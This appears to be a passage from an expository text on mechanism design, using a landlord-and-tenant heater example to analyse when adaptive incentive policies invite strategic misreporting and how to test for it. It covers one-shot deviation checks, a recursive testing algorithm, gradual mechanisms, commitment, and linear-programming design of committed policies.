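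This is a good reason not to assume that every adaptive policy invites misreports, but the simulations make manipulation fairly hard. The largest incentive was only 0.90 pounds, which is small compared with the random part of each choice. The agent also had to choose one profile and imitate it throughout, so it couldn't save its misreports for the rounds where misreporting would hurt it least.

### Why the landlord cannot see the misreport

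The landlord sees the tenant refuse 2 dollars and then accept 6, as a truthful high-gap tenant would. Under the belief update that Reddi and Brunskill describe, she assigns probability one to a threshold of 6 after the refusal, and his acceptance the following week is consistent with that belief. But if both kinds of tenant refuse the first offer, she learns nothing from the refusal and should still think a low gap is as likely as a high one.

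Güçlü and colleagues use this kind of imitation to show that the problem isn't limited to any one learning rule. In their model, the principal sees the agent's actions with random noise and estimates its type. An agent of one type can shift its actions so that, for the same noise, the principal sees exactly what it would have seen from a neighbouring type, and so makes the same estimate for both. If the principal is good at telling the two types apart, the agent can effectively move the estimate where it wants by imitating the other type. They conclude that the principal can't do well against both types when the agent can manipulate its actions enough.

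The landlord can't detect the problem by looking back over the results either. Judging by the tenant's responses, the landlord started too low. Offering 6 in both weeks would have cost her 12 dollars instead of 16, so she appears to have lost 4 dollars by experimenting. But if a low-gap tenant had been truthful, offering 2 in both weeks would have cost her only 4 dollars, so her real loss is 12. Amin and colleagues make the same point about a seller whose buyer accepts only very low prices. In hindsight, a low price seems best, and the faster the seller learns from the responses, the sooner it will offer that price.

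A second observation can help when the agent has more options than yes or no. In the model of Dahleh and colleagues, an agent who pretended to be another type in the first stage would prefer to choose its second-stage effort according to its true type. A principal who can see that effort can penalise a mismatch with the pretended type, although the model shows that only an infinite penalty guarantees consistency for every type. The landlord has no mismatch to penalise, because both tenants truthfully accept 6 dollars.

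Dogan and colleagues conclude that a principal who cannot see the agent's rewards cannot prevent this kind of deception in their setting, though one who knows more about the agent's preferences might be able to. The landlord could, for example, find out how often the tenant uses the spare room.

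## Testing a policy over a longer horizon

With two rounds, the landlord only has to compare the offer that follows an acceptance with the one that follows a refusal. With more rounds, the later offers also depend on how the tenant answers the ones in between, so she has to compare the most he could earn after each response.

### The condition at each history

A *history* is the list of offers and responses so far. After a history h, let d be the next offer, and let W(h) be the most that an agent with reservation gap r can earn from then until the end, discounting later rounds by γ. Write hA for the history that results if the agent accepts d, and hR for the one that results if it refuses. After the last round W is zero, and before that

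W(h) = max{ d − r + γW(hA), γW(hR) }.

If the agent's gap is below the offer, the truthful response is to accept, and this is optimal exactly when

d − r ≥ γ[W(hR) − W(hA)].

In words, the surplus from accepting now must be at least γ times what refusing adds to the agent's best future payoff. If the gap is above the offer, the truthful response is to refuse, and this is optimal exactly when

r − d ≥ γ[W(hA) − W(hR)].

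A policy that rewards acceptance can violate this second inequality. Suppose the landlord offers 5 dollars this week, and will offer 20 next week only if the tenant accepts. A tenant with a gap of 12 loses 7 dollars by accepting this week but gains 8 next week, so he accepts an offer he dislikes. The landlord would conclude that the tenant's threshold is 5.

Truthful responses are optimal from the start only if each type's inequality holds at every history that type reaches by answering truthfully. The tester also has to consider other histories, because W(hR) and W(hA) depend on everything the agent could do later, including further misreports.

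### Checking one response at a time

Over 20 weeks, a tenant can answer in more than a million ways, but the tester doesn't have to compare each of these with answering truthfully. *Accountability in Dynamic Networks* (2016) defines a *one-shot deviation* as a strategy that departs once from the prescribed behaviour and follows it afterwards. According to the *one-shot deviation principle*, if no such deviation is profitable after any history, no series of misreports is profitable either.

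With a finite horizon, the proof works by removing misreports one at a time, starting with the last. Suppose the agent plans several misreports. It answers truthfully after the last one, so, viewed from the history at which it occurs, that misreport is a one-shot deviation. If one-shot deviations don't raise the agent's payoff there, the agent loses nothing by answering truthfully from that point on. The same argument then applies to the new plan, which has one fewer misreport. No removal lowers the agent's payoff, so answering truthfully throughout gives it at least as high a payoff as the original plan.

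The last misreport may come after earlier ones, so the tester has to include histories that a truthful agent of that type would never produce. Suppose the landlord with the electric heater tries to discourage bargaining by ignoring single refusals. She offers 2 dollars a week for three weeks, and raises the offer to 6 only after two refusals in a row. Without discounting, the tenant with a gap of 0.50 has these options:

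| Responses | Total gain |
|---|---|
| Accept every week | 4.50 |
| Refuse once, in any week | 3.00 |
| Refuse twice, then accept 6 | 5.50 |

After the tenant has refused once, accepting 2 dollars in both remaining weeks earns him 3, while refusing again earns him 5.50. She will miss this problem with the policy if she checks only single refusals by a tenant who is otherwise truthful.

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *On Incentive Compatibility in Dynamic Mechanism Design With Exit Option*, prove a version of the principle that requires checking only truthful histories. Their agent reports a private state each period and can also leave. The state changes over time, and its next value depends only on its current value and the principal's past allocations. An agent who has lied is therefore in the same position as an honest agent with the same current state and the same reports on record. This doesn't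 carry over to the tenant, because his gap stays the same. Once he has refused 2 dollars with a gap of 0.50, no honest tenant with that gap could be in his position.

Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, requires honesty to be optimal at every state, including states the agent reaches by deviating. The framework is meant for AI agents whose current behaviour can affect what they are later allowed to do, though it also covers other principals and agents. The agent can take a hidden action after its report, so the tester has to pair each false report with the action that would then be best for the agent. The landlord would need this stronger test if she couldn't see the thermostat, since the tenant could then take her 15 dollars and leave the heat at 23 degrees.

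An infinite horizon has no last round to work backwards from. Tian adds the condition that payoffs in the distant future become negligible, whatever the agent does. Discounting ensures this in the landlord's game. If γ is 0.9 and no offer exceeds 20 dollars, everything the tenant could earn after the hundredth week is worth about half a cent today. A long plan of misreports can therefore be cut short without changing its value much. *Implementability of Honest Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making with Dynamic Population* (2020) uses such a shortened plan in its proof, in which the agent copies the misreports for a limited number of periods and reports honestly in all others.

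Requiring honesty after every history is stricter than requiring strategy-proofness from the start. Suppose the heater landlord offers 6 dollars a week for as long as the tenant accepts. If he refuses the first offer, she drops to 2, and returns to 6 only if he refuses that too. A tenant who likes 6 dollars does best by accepting it every week, and one who doesn't like it does best by refusing everything, so the policy is strategy-proof. But if the low-gap tenant refused the first offer by mistake, he would gain by refusing the 2 dollars too. This matters if the landlord expects mistakes. If she doesn't, she can apply the inequalities with W at truthful histories only, and the policy passes.

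### Two rounds with a continuous range of gaps

As before, d is the first offer, and d_A and d_R are the second offers after an acceptance and a refusal. If γ is above zero and the agent's gap could be any number in a range that extends on both sides of d, a two-round policy is strategy-proof exactly when d_A and d_R are equal or neither exceeds d. This is our own derivation, not a published theorem.

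We first show that these policies pass. If d_A and d_R are equal, the first response has no effect on the second offer, and the one-round proof applies to each round separately. Now suppose they differ but neither exceeds d. An agent with a gap above d would turn down either second offer, so it has no reason to accept a first offer it dislikes. An agent with a gap below d gets d − r immediately by accepting. If it refuses, the most it can get is γ(d_R − r), which is no larger, because d_R is at most d and γ is at most 1.

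For the other direction, suppose d_A and d_R differ and the larger one exceeds d. There are two cases:

- If the larger offer follows a refusal, take an agent whose gap is just below d. Refusing costs it almost nothing now. In the second round it gains about γ times the smaller of d_R − d and d_R − d_A. This amount is positive and doesn't shrink as the gap approaches d, so an agent close enough to d gains by refusing.
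- If the larger offer follows an acceptance, take an agent whose gap is just above d. Accepting costs it almost nothing, and it later gains about γ times the smaller of d_A − d and d_A − d_R. An agent close enough to d therefore accepts an offer it dislikes.

As in the heater example, discounting reduces the number of types that misreport but never eliminates them.

Given this result, the landlord gains little by basing her second offer on the tenant's first response. If neither second offer exceeds d, a tenant who truthfully refuses d will also refuse d_R. The landlord would get the same responses at the same cost by deciding before the first week to offer d and then d_A. She can do better by reacting when only a few gaps are possible and none is close to her opening offer. This is why the policy in the original heater example was safe for a tenant who discounted the second week heavily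 enough.

### A policy that fails only in the third round

A policy that passes this test may still fail when the game lasts longer. Suppose the heater landlord first offers the tenant 6 dollars. If he accepts, she lowers her next offer to 2, and if he then refuses the 2, she returns to 6. If he refuses the first offer, she keeps offering 6.

Over two weeks, neither possible second offer exceeds 6, so the policy is strategy-proof for every gap. The tenant with a gap of 0.50 gains 5.50 and then 1.50 by answering truthfully, 7 in total. If he refuses the first offer, he gains only 5.50.

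With a third week, his options after accepting the first offer are as follows, without discounting:

| Second and third responses | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 2, accept 2 | 5.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 8.50 |
| Refuse 2, accept 6 | 5.50 | 0 | 5.50 | 11.00 |

After he accepts the opening 6, the remaining two weeks are the same as the original heater example, so he again misreports at discount factors above 0.375. A two-week test cannot detect the landlord's return to 6, because it never happens in that time. If she tries the policy for two weeks and then extends it to a year, she has to test the year-long version separately.

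### An algorithm for the largest gain

Reddi and Brunskill leave it to future work to design strategy-proof policies and algorithms for finding equilibrium policies. Testing a given policy is much easier. The agent knows its own gap, and the policy determines what follows each response, so the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process.

The agent's best plan can therefore come from a recursion over rounds and belief intervals, much like the one for the principal. The difference is that the offers are now fixed and the agent chooses the responses. The tester runs the recursion once for each type:

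```
for each type r:
    for every state s:
        best[0, s] = 0
        truth[0, s] = 0
    for h = 1 to H:                      # rounds remaining
        for every state s:               # belief interval (i, j)
            d = offer(h, s)
            a = next(s, d, accept)
            b = next(s, d, refuse)
            best[h, s] = max(d - r + γ * best[h-1, a],
                             γ * best[h-1, b])
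            if d >= r:
                truth[h, s] = d - r + γ * truth[h-1, a]
            else:
                truth[h, s] = γ * truth[h-1, b]
    gain[r] = best[H, start] - truth[H, start]
report the largest gain[r], the type r and its best responses
```

If the largest gain is zero, the policy is strategy-proof for the types tested. If it is positive, the output includes a counterexample.

Consider the landlord's three-week plan for the cooler flat, in which she opens with 10 dollars and goes up to 15 and then 20 for as long as the tenant refuses. Without discounting, the algorithm gives these results in dollars:

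| Reservation gap | Truthful total | Best total | Best responses | Gain from misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 24 | Refuse 10, accept 15 twice | 3 |
| 7 | 9 | 16 | Refuse 10, accept 15 twice | 7 |
| 12 | 6 | 8 | Refuse 10 and 15, accept 20 | 2 |
| 18 | 2 | 2 | Refuse 10 and 15, accept 20 | 0 |

In her two-week plan, only tenants with gaps between 10 and 15 gained by misreporting. Over the longer horizon, nearly every tenant with a gap below 15 gains, because he can collect the higher payment more than once or hold out for the top offer. Under her prior, the misreports raise her expected cost from 139 dollars to 160, which is more than the 150 she would have paid by offering 20 every week.

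The algorithm is fast because many histories share a state. With 20 incentives, 52 weeks and 100 types, it needs about 1.1 million steps, although there are about 4.5 quadrillion possible sequences of responses. But the tester can merge two histories only if the policy treats them the same way from then on. Tian calls a summary of the history that meets this requirement a sufficient public state, and notes that the full history always qualifies. A belief interval is sufficient for the three-week plan, but for the landlord who waits for two refusals in a row, the state must also include whether the tenant refused the previous offer.

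#### Choosing the types to test

The gap r could be any number, but the tester needs only a few values. Any fixed plan of responses earns the agent a discounted sum of payments minus r times the discounted number of acceptances, which is a straight line in r. The agent's best payoff at each r is the highest of these lines, so it is convex in r. Between two neighbouring amounts on the list, every gap leads to the same truthful responses, so the truthful payoff is a single straight line. The gain from misreporting is the best payoff minus the truthful payoff, so it is also convex over that interval and is largest at one of its ends.

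The tester therefore only needs to calculate the gain at both ends of each stretch, using the truthful responses for the gaps inside it. For offers of 5, 10, 15 and 20 dollars, eight calculations cover every gap from 0 to 20. In the three-week plan, the gain approaches 10 dollars as the gap rises towards 10. If the tester had checked only the four gaps in the table, the tester would have found a largest gain of only 7 dollars.

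#### Responses that contradict earlier beliefs

The algorithm's "next" step must handle every possible response, including ones the landlord considers impossible. Suppose her belief interval runs from 5 to 15 dollars and she offers 15. A truthful tenant would accept, but a strategic one might refuse, which would rule out every threshold in the interval. Reddi and Brunskill's formula for the updated probabilities would then divide by zero. Their planning algorithm avoids this case by assuming the agent accepts the top offer in every remaining round.

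The designer has to say what happens instead, and whether the policy passes can depend on that choice. Suppose the landlord is certain from the start that 15 dollars is enough, and plans to offer it each week for three weeks. A tenant with a gap of 12 dollars gains 9 dollars by accepting every time. If the landlord would respond to a refusal by offering 15 dollars again, the tenant has no reason to refuse. But if she would conclude that she was wrong and offer 20 dollars from then on, he gains 16 dollars by refusing the first offer and accepting the next two.

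Raising the offer would be sensible if the tenant's gap really were larger than she thought, but she can't raise it for an honest tenant without also raising it for one who pretends. She could instead make no further offers after such a refusal. This removes the tenant's reason to pretend, but leaves her with the heating cost if her initial belief was wrong.

### Splitting one question into several

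Under her plan, the landlord learns the tenant's threshold in small steps. These steps might cause the tenant's misreports, and she might avoid the misreports by asking for everything at once. Wang and Zheng (2025), in *On the Dominance of Truth-telling in Gradual Mechanisms*, study when honesty remains a dominant strategy after a procedure splits a question into steps. In a *gradual mechanism*, each agent describes its type by choosing from a list of categories, and each later choice narrows the previous one. An honest agent always has a truthful option, and no agent can contradict its earlier choices.

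To compare this with the landlord's plan, imagine that she asks the tenant for his threshold and then makes the payments that an honest tenant with that threshold would have received:

| Stated threshold | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Gain for a tenant with a gap of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 15 | None | 15 | 15 | 16 |
| 20 | None | None | 20 | 13 |

The tenant would say 15, so he has a reason to lie even when there is only one question. Wang and Zheng prove that a gradual mechanism can make honesty dominant only if the rule behind it is strategy-proof when everyone reports at once. The landlord's rule isn't, so splitting the question differently wouldn't make honesty dominant.

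They also prove that, in a gradual mechanism, it is enough to check whether any type gains by consistently imitating another. The landlord can do this quickly by hand, by comparing the payments for each pair of thresholds. But the check relies on their assumption that agents can't contradict themselves. She can't enforce this, since a tenant is always free to turn money down. For example, when she is certain that 15 dollars is enough, the profitable refusal doesn't imitate any type she considers possible, so the imitation check would miss it, though the algorithm would find it.

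With several agents, splitting the question can create a new reason to lie. Wang and Zheng give an example in which three people each receive one of the items a, b and c. The first person gets her favourite, the second gets her favourite of the remaining two, and the third gets what is left. If they report their full rankings simultaneously, honesty is a dominant strategy.

Now suppose the second person reports first, and the first person learns whether that report ranks a highest before making her own choice. The first person might take a if it does, and b otherwise. If the second person's true ranking is a, b, c, an honest report gets her b. If she pretends to like b best, the first person takes b and she gets a. The assignment rule is the same, but the first person can now react to the second person's report.

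To find which part of such a procedure causes the trouble, Wang and Zheng break it down into three kinds of change:

- Splitting asks an agent for more detail at the end, when only the administrator will see the answer.
- Coalescing merges two consecutive questions to the same agent if the agent learns nothing in between.
- Illuminating gives an agent more information about what others have reported before it answers.

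Splitting and coalescing never affect whether honesty is dominant, but illuminating can if it lets one agent react in a way that makes another agent worse off reporting honestly than lying. The paper shows that a sequence of these changes, with illuminating applied in reverse, turns any gradual mechanism into a single round of simultaneous reports. If the underlying rule is strategy-proof, honesty remains dominant exactly when every illuminating step preserves the other agents' incentives.

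This requirement resembles obvious dominance, a stricter standard under which honesty must do at least as well as a lie even if the other agents react differently to the two. *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (2016) had already shown that if any procedure can carry out a rule with honesty obviously dominant, some procedure with gradual revelation can too.

Whether a bidder gains by lying can depend on what the other bidders learn during the auction. Suppose two bidders each value an item at 1 or 2. The price starts at 1 and rises to 2 only if both stay in. If both leave at 1, or both stay until 2, a random draw picks the winner. Suppose also that the second bidder sees the first bidder's decision and copies it. A first bidder with a value of 2 gains nothing by staying, since she would pay 2 if she won. If she leaves at 1, as if her value were 1, the other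 bidder leaves too, and she has an even chance of winning the item for 1. Her expected gain from lying is therefore 0.50.

With three bidders, the third can safely learn whether the first two have both stayed in. The first bidder's decision affects this information only if the second has stayed. In that case, the first bidder can't win if she leaves, and would have to pay 2 if she stays and wins. She gains nothing either way if her value is 2, and might lose money by staying if it is 1, so honesty is still optimal whatever the third bidder does.

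When there is only one tenant, nobody but the landlord reacts to his answers, and her reactions are already part of the policy. If she makes offers to several tenants who can see each other's responses, she has to test for both problems.

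## Committing to offers in advance

When a test reveals a profitable misreport, the landlord has to change her policy. If she can bind herself to any policy she chooses, perhaps by writing it into the lease, she can get honest answers by giving up some of what she might have learned from them, most simply by ignoring the answers altogether.

### Constant offers

Under a constant policy, the principal offers the same incentive δ in every round, whatever the agent does. The agent's response in one round can't change any later offer, so the one-round proof applies to each round separately. The policy is therefore strategy-proof for every gap, discount factor and horizon.

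The landlord therefore doesn't need to know how patient the tenant is or how long he will stay. The same proof covers any schedule she fixes in advance, such as 2 dollars this week and 6 the next. But varying the offer gains her nothing. The expected cost of a fixed schedule is the sum of its weekly costs, so she does best to repeat the cheapest single offer.

In the heater example, where the tenant's gap is equally likely to be 0.50 or 5.50, her costs over two weeks are as follows, in dollars:

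| Policy | Cost, low gap | Cost, high gap | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 4 | 20 | 12 |
| Always 5 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Always 6 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2, then 2 or 6, if the tenant is truthful | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| 2, then 2 or 6, if he plans ahead | 16 | 16 | 16 |

She can't get the cost down to 10 dollars, because that requires the low-gap tenant to answer honestly when he would earn more by refusing. A constant offer costs her 12 dollars, which is 2 more than this ideal and 4 less than the plan he exploits.

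Over H weeks, a constant offer of 2 or 6 costs the landlord 6H dollars. The reactive plan costs her 4H + 2 dollars with an honest tenant and 6H + 4 with a strategic one. Over a year, these come to 312, 210 and 316 dollars. The constant offer still saves her only 4 dollars if the tenant is strategic, but it now costs her 102 dollars more if the tenant is honest.

For the cooler flat, a constant 15 dollars costs 144 over three weeks, compared with 160 for the landlord's reactive plan once tenants misreport.

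A constant offer of 2 dollars depends heavily on the landlord's commitment to it. If the tenant refuses it in the first week, the landlord knows that his gap is 5.50, and she could save 4 dollars in the second week by offering 6. If he expects her to raise the offer, she is back to the plan he can exploit. *Commitment and Fairness in a Continuing Regulatory Relationship* (Baron and Besanko, 1987) describes the same temptation for a regulator who cannot commit and so exploits whatever a firm reveals.

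### Paying for an honest answer

The landlord can still react to the tenant's answer if she makes honesty worth his while. Suppose she opens with 2 dollars, then offers 5 if he accepts and 6 if he refuses. The tenant's total gains are:

| Reservation gap | Accept 2 first | Refuse 2 first | Best response to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.50 + 4.50 = 6.00 | 5.50 | Accept |
| 5.50 | −3.50 | 0.50 | Refuse |

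Both types respond truthfully. The low-gap tenant costs her 7 dollars and the high-gap tenant 16, for an expected cost of 11.50, which is 50 cents less than with the best constant offer. To get a truthful answer from the low-gap tenant, she pays him 3 dollars more than under the plan that drops back to 2 after an acceptance. Any second offer of at least 4.50 would have been enough to keep him truthful, and 5 is the lowest on her list that qualifies.

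Unlike a constant offer, the plan works only if she is right about the possible gaps. A tenant with a gap of 1.50 also has a threshold of 2, but he would gain 4.50 dollars by refusing first and only 4 dollars by accepting first.

It also doesn't extend easily to a third week. If she keeps offering 5 after an acceptance and 6 after a refusal, the low-gap tenant gains 10.50 by answering honestly and 11 by refusing the first offer. She can restore honesty by offering 6 in the third week regardless of earlier answers, but her expected cost is then 17.50, still only 50 cents less than the 18 she would pay with a constant offer.

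She makes even this small saving only because her list of offers is so coarse. If she could offer any amount, offering 0.50 in both weeks would cost 1 dollar with the low-gap tenant and 20 with the other, or 10.50 on average. To get an honest answer, she would have to pay the low-gap tenant at least 6 dollars over the two weeks, since he could otherwise gain 5 by waiting for an offer of 5.50. Her expected cost would be 10.75, so the answer would no longer be worth paying for. With the original list, the low-gap tenant gets at least 1.50 more than he needs each time he accepts, so part of what she pays for his honesty is money she would have paid him anyway.

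### Why the best long contract repeats a short one

Economists know a general version of this result from the regulation of firms with private costs. Baron and Besanko (1984), in *Regulation Information in a continuing Relationship*, study a regulator who can commit to a policy for the whole relationship. The firm's costs may change in ways only the firm observes, and the best policy depends on how well one period's costs predict later ones. Laffont and Tirole (1988) summarise the two extreme cases. If the firm's private information stays the same throughout, the best long contract is the best one-period contract. If it changes independently each period, the regulator loses nothing to private information after the first period. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* credits Baron and Besanko with showing that full commitment makes the problem "essentially static".

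The heater example shows why repetition is best when the gap is fixed and any payment is possible. Let q be the share of weeks in which the high-gap tenant switches the heater off. The landlord has to pay him at least 5.50q a week on average. The low-gap tenant could copy his responses and gain at least 5q a week, so an honest low-gap tenant must gain at least as much. If he switches the heater off every week, she has to pay him at least 0.50 + 5q. Her expected weekly cost is therefore at least

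½ · (0.50 + 5q) + ½ · [5.50q + 10(1 − q)] = 5.25 + 0.25q.

The cost is lowest at q = 0, which she can achieve with a constant offer of 0.50. If the probability of a low gap were below about 47%, the cost would fall as q rose, and her best choice would be q = 1, a constant offer of 5.50. Because the cost is linear in q, she never gains by choosing a value between 0 and 1. A plan that reacts to the first answer produces such a value, because the high-gap tenant refuses at first and accepts later.

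The result depends on several conditions besides commitment and a fixed gap. The principal must be free to choose any payment, as the coarse list showed, and the two sides must discount the future equally. Suppose the tenant gives the second week half the weight of the first, while the landlord weights both weeks equally. The landlord could open with 3 dollars, then offer 0.50 after an acceptance or 5.50 after a refusal. The low-gap tenant would gain 2.50 either way, so he would be willing to accept, and her expected cost would be 9.50 instead of 10.50. She can pay an impatient tenant less to respond truthfully because he puts less weight on the later payment he could get by refusing.

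In the other extreme case, the private information changes every period, as when the tenant works in the spare room some weeks and not others. He knows this week's gap when he signs the lease, but not next week's, which is again equally likely to be 0.50 or 5.50. The landlord promises him 5.50 for switching off the heater next week. Whatever his gap is this week, the promise is worth 2.50 to him on average, so she can charge him 2.50 for it now. Her net cost for the second week is then 3 dollars, which is what switching off costs him on average. She couldn't do better even if she could see his gap. But this requires charging him in advance, which a principal who only offers payments can't do.

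### Contracts that respond to effort

A yes or no reveals little about the tenant, but Dahleh and colleagues study an agent whose first action can reveal its type completely. In their example, an insurer monitors a driver for a while and then sets his premium. A driver who knows this may drive with unusual care until the monitoring ends.

In their model, the agent chooses an effort level a in each of two stages. The principal pays a rate u for each unit of effort, and the agent's payoff in a stage is

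ua − θφ(a).

Here φ is a cost function that rises ever more steeply, and the type θ is higher for agents who find effort harder. The principal announces the first-stage rate, u₁, and a rule, u₂(a₁), that sets the second-stage rate according to the first-stage effort. In the second stage, the agent chooses the effort that is best for it at that rate.

An honest agent chooses its first-stage effort so that θφ′(a₁) = u₁, where φ′ is the slope of the cost function. The principal knows u₁ and φ, so it can calculate θ exactly. But as noted earlier, if θ can be any positive number, only a constant u₂ keeps the agent honest, so the principal can't use what it has learned.

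To see why, let φ(a) = a²/2, and take an agent with θ = 1 facing a first-stage rate of 2. Its honest effort is 2. Suppose the second-stage rate is 1 + a₁/2, so honest effort in the first stage gives the agent a second-stage rate of 2 and a total payoff of 4. If the agent raises its first-stage effort to 2.1, it loses 0.005 in the first stage but gains 0.101 in the second. The loss is small because slight changes from the honest effort hardly affect the first-stage payoff, whereas the second-stage rate rises in proportion to the exaggeration. The agent does best with a first-stage effort of about 3.33, for a total payoff of 4.67.

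For this cost function, the proof is short. An agent whose honest effort is a has no reason to choose b instead exactly when

u₂(b)² − u₂(a)² ≤ u₁²(b − a)²/a².

Every effort is honest for some type, so the condition also holds with a and b exchanged. If we divide the distance between any two efforts into n equal steps, each step can change u₂² by at most the order of 1/n², so all n steps can change it by at most the order of 1/n. Since n can be as large as we like, u₂ can't change at all. For other cost functions, Dahleh and colleagues replace the squared distance with the height of the cost curve above its tangent, which also shrinks faster than the distance.

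With only a few types, no type has an honest effort at the intermediate steps, and the argument fails. This is why a reactive rate of up to 2.83 could work in the earlier example with honest efforts of 1 and 2, where an agent had to reach 2 to earn it. If an effort of 1.5 were enough, the agent with the lower honest effort would lose only 0.25 in the first stage by reaching it instead of 1, and the higher rate could be no more than about 2.24. The principal has the widest choice of rates when the required effort equals the honest effort of the type it wants to reward.

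When types are continuous, the landlord's accept-or-refuse game is less restrictive than one where the agent chooses effort. Her second offer can depend on the tenant's first answer, as long as the second offer never exceeds the first. One reason for the difference is that an agent choosing effort can exaggerate by a tiny amount, so every type can misreport and lose almost nothing. The tenant can only accept or refuse, so he loses almost nothing from the wrong answer only if his gap is close to the offer.

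The other reason is that every type gains something from a higher rate of pay, whereas an offer below the tenant's gap is worth nothing to him. Suppose the landlord opens with 6 dollars and would drop to 5 after one answer and 2 after the other. The tenants who would lose least by misreporting have gaps near 6, and they would turn down both later offers, so they have no reason to care which one she makes.

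### Penalties for inconsistent effort

Dahleh and colleagues also consider a principal who observes the second-stage effort and can adjust the payment afterwards. An honest agent's two efforts are related because both depend on the same θ. With φ(a) = a²/2, its second effort should be a₁ · u₂(a₁)/u₁. The principal adjusts the payment by penalizing any other second effort and charging an amount, f(a₁), that depends on the first effort.

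The agent that exaggerated its effort to 3.33 earned a second-stage rate of 2.67 as a result. At that rate, an agent for whom 3.33 was honest would find effort easier and choose 4.44, while the exaggerating agent would rather choose 2.67. If the penalty forces the exaggerating agent up to 4.44, its total payoff falls to 3.09, less than it would have earned by being honest.

But the penalty doesn't deter small exaggerations. If the agent chooses 2.1 in the first stage and the matching effort of about 2.15 in the second, its total is 4.09, still more than 4. To cancel the extra pay from a slight exaggeration, the charge has to rise with first-stage effort by the increase in the second-stage rate multiplied by the second-stage effort. A first-stage effort of 2.1 adds about 0.10 to the charge, which lowers the total to 3.99. Honest agents who make more effort also pay the higher charge, so the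 principal takes back part of what the higher rate gives them.

The paper states that a suitable charge works for any differentiable rule u₂, but the proof also requires that the matching second effort not fall too steeply as the first effort rises. Suppose the first rate is 1 and the second is 4/a₁². Even with the charge from the paper's formula, an agent with θ = 1 gains about 0.06 by raising its first effort from 1 to 1.1. This problem doesn't arise when raising the first effort never lowers the second rate, as would be true for the careful driver.

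The penalty for inconsistency has to be infinite to work for every type, because an agent that finds effort extremely hard would pay any finite fine to avoid making an effort meant for someone else. The agent in the example finds effort less hard, so a fine of 1.58 would be enough to make it choose 4.44 after an exaggerated effort of 3.33. A finite fine would therefore work if the principal knew an upper limit on θ.

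### When patience helps the principal

In the heater example, the tenant misreports only if he cares enough about the second week. In other cases, a principal does better with a patient agent. In *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes (2008) consider a principal who wants an agent to follow a particular plan of behaviour, such as a teacher who wants a student to form certain study habits. The principal guesses the agent's preferences and offers incentives that would produce the target behaviour if the guess were right. If the agent does something else, the principal rules out every set of preferences that doesn't fit this response and guesses again.

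This method assumes that the agent ignores future offers. Zhang and Parkes note in a footnote that a strategic agent may misrepresent its preferences. They add that a simple rule can still teach it the target behaviour if the agent is patient enough and the principal can afford the necessary incentives. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) handles strategic agents by treating the procedure as a game.

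Zhang, Chen and Parkes set out the conditions for this result in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*. The principal must care only about whether the target behaviour occurs, and the agent must prefer any of the principal's changes to none. The agent may still try to influence which incentives it gets, but it doesn't want the principal to stop offering them. The more it values the future, the more it would lose if the offers stopped.

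The first condition rules out most landlords. Suppose the heater landlord cares only about having the heater off. She offers 2 dollars, then 5, then 6, and goes on paying whatever amount the tenant accepts for as long as he keeps the heater off. If he refuses all three offers, she stops for good. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no fixed end to the arrangement, the low-gap tenant's options are worth the following to him at the start:

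| Offer he accepts | Week he accepts it | Value to him in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 15.00 |
| 5 | 2 | 40.50 |
| 6 | 3 | 44.55 |

He holds out until the third week and keeps the heater off from then on. The landlord gets the behaviour she wanted but pays three times as much as she needed to. The guarantee covers only what the agent ends up doing, so it isn't enough for a principal who is also trying to keep costs down.

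### Computing the best committed policy

The landlord could work out her options by hand because she had two types of tenant, two weeks and three possible offers. *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2021) gives a general method for computing the best policy. In the paper's model, the agent privately observes a state in each round, such as how a research project is going, and reports it to the principal. The principal then takes an action and may set a payment, following a policy it committed to at the start. The policy can depend on everything that has happened so far, and the state can change in response to the principal's actions.

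Their method is a linear program, which optimizes a weighted sum of unknowns subject to limits on other weighted sums of them. The principal's expected payoff includes the product of the probability of each action after each history and the payment that goes with it, so it isn't linear in those two quantities. Zhang and Conitzer therefore use as unknowns the overall probability of reaching each history and taking a given action there, and the payment multiplied by the probability of making it.

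For each history, true state and possible lie, a constraint then requires that honesty give at least as high a payoff as telling that lie once and being honest afterwards. As with the landlord's policies, ruling out single lies also rules out plans with several lies, provided that the constraints also cover histories that honest reports could never produce. To include these histories, the program gives impossible changes of state a dummy probability of one, which doesn't count towards either side's payoff.

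A designer can add constraints that limit the payments or let the agent leave at any time, and can include the agent's discount factor. The policy can also randomise. Suppose the landlord offers the heater tenant 2 dollars, and offers 2 again if he accepts. If he refuses, she tosses a coin to decide whether to offer 6 dollars or nothing. The low-gap tenant accepts, because he gains 3 dollars by being honest and an average of 2.75 by refusing. Her expected cost is 11 dollars, which is less than under either the constant offer or the plan that pays 5 after an acceptance. Raising the chance of the 6-dollar offer to 6/11 makes the low-gap tenant exactly indifferent and lowers her expected cost to about 10.91 dollars.

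She would have to commit to the coin toss as well, because after a refusal she would always rather offer 6 than nothing. A landlord who can't credibly randomise needs a deterministic policy, and finding the best one can be much harder. The problem is NP-hard even with a single round, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Zhang and Conitzer suggest adding yes-or-no variables to their program and using commercial software, which often solves practical cases well.

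Even with randomisation, the program grows very quickly with the horizon. With two states, three actions and ten rounds, it has to cover about 60 million histories. Zhang and Conitzer prove that when the horizon can be long, it is NP-hard to guarantee the principal even slightly more than seven-eighths of the best achievable payoff, so the difficulty isn't specific to their method.

Myopic agents are much easier to plan for. The best policy depends only on the round, the current state, and the previous state and action, and the time to compute it grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The principal has to make honesty worthwhile only in the current round, and can use the agent's answer in later rounds without weakening its incentive to be honest now.

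The principal may need a longer memory when the agent plans ahead. A policy based only on the current state and round is good enough if the principal can see the state directly, but if the principal relies on a strategic agent's reports, such a policy can be arbitrarily worse than one based on the whole history. The landlord's coin toss is a simple use of memory, since it punishes a refusal in the previous week.

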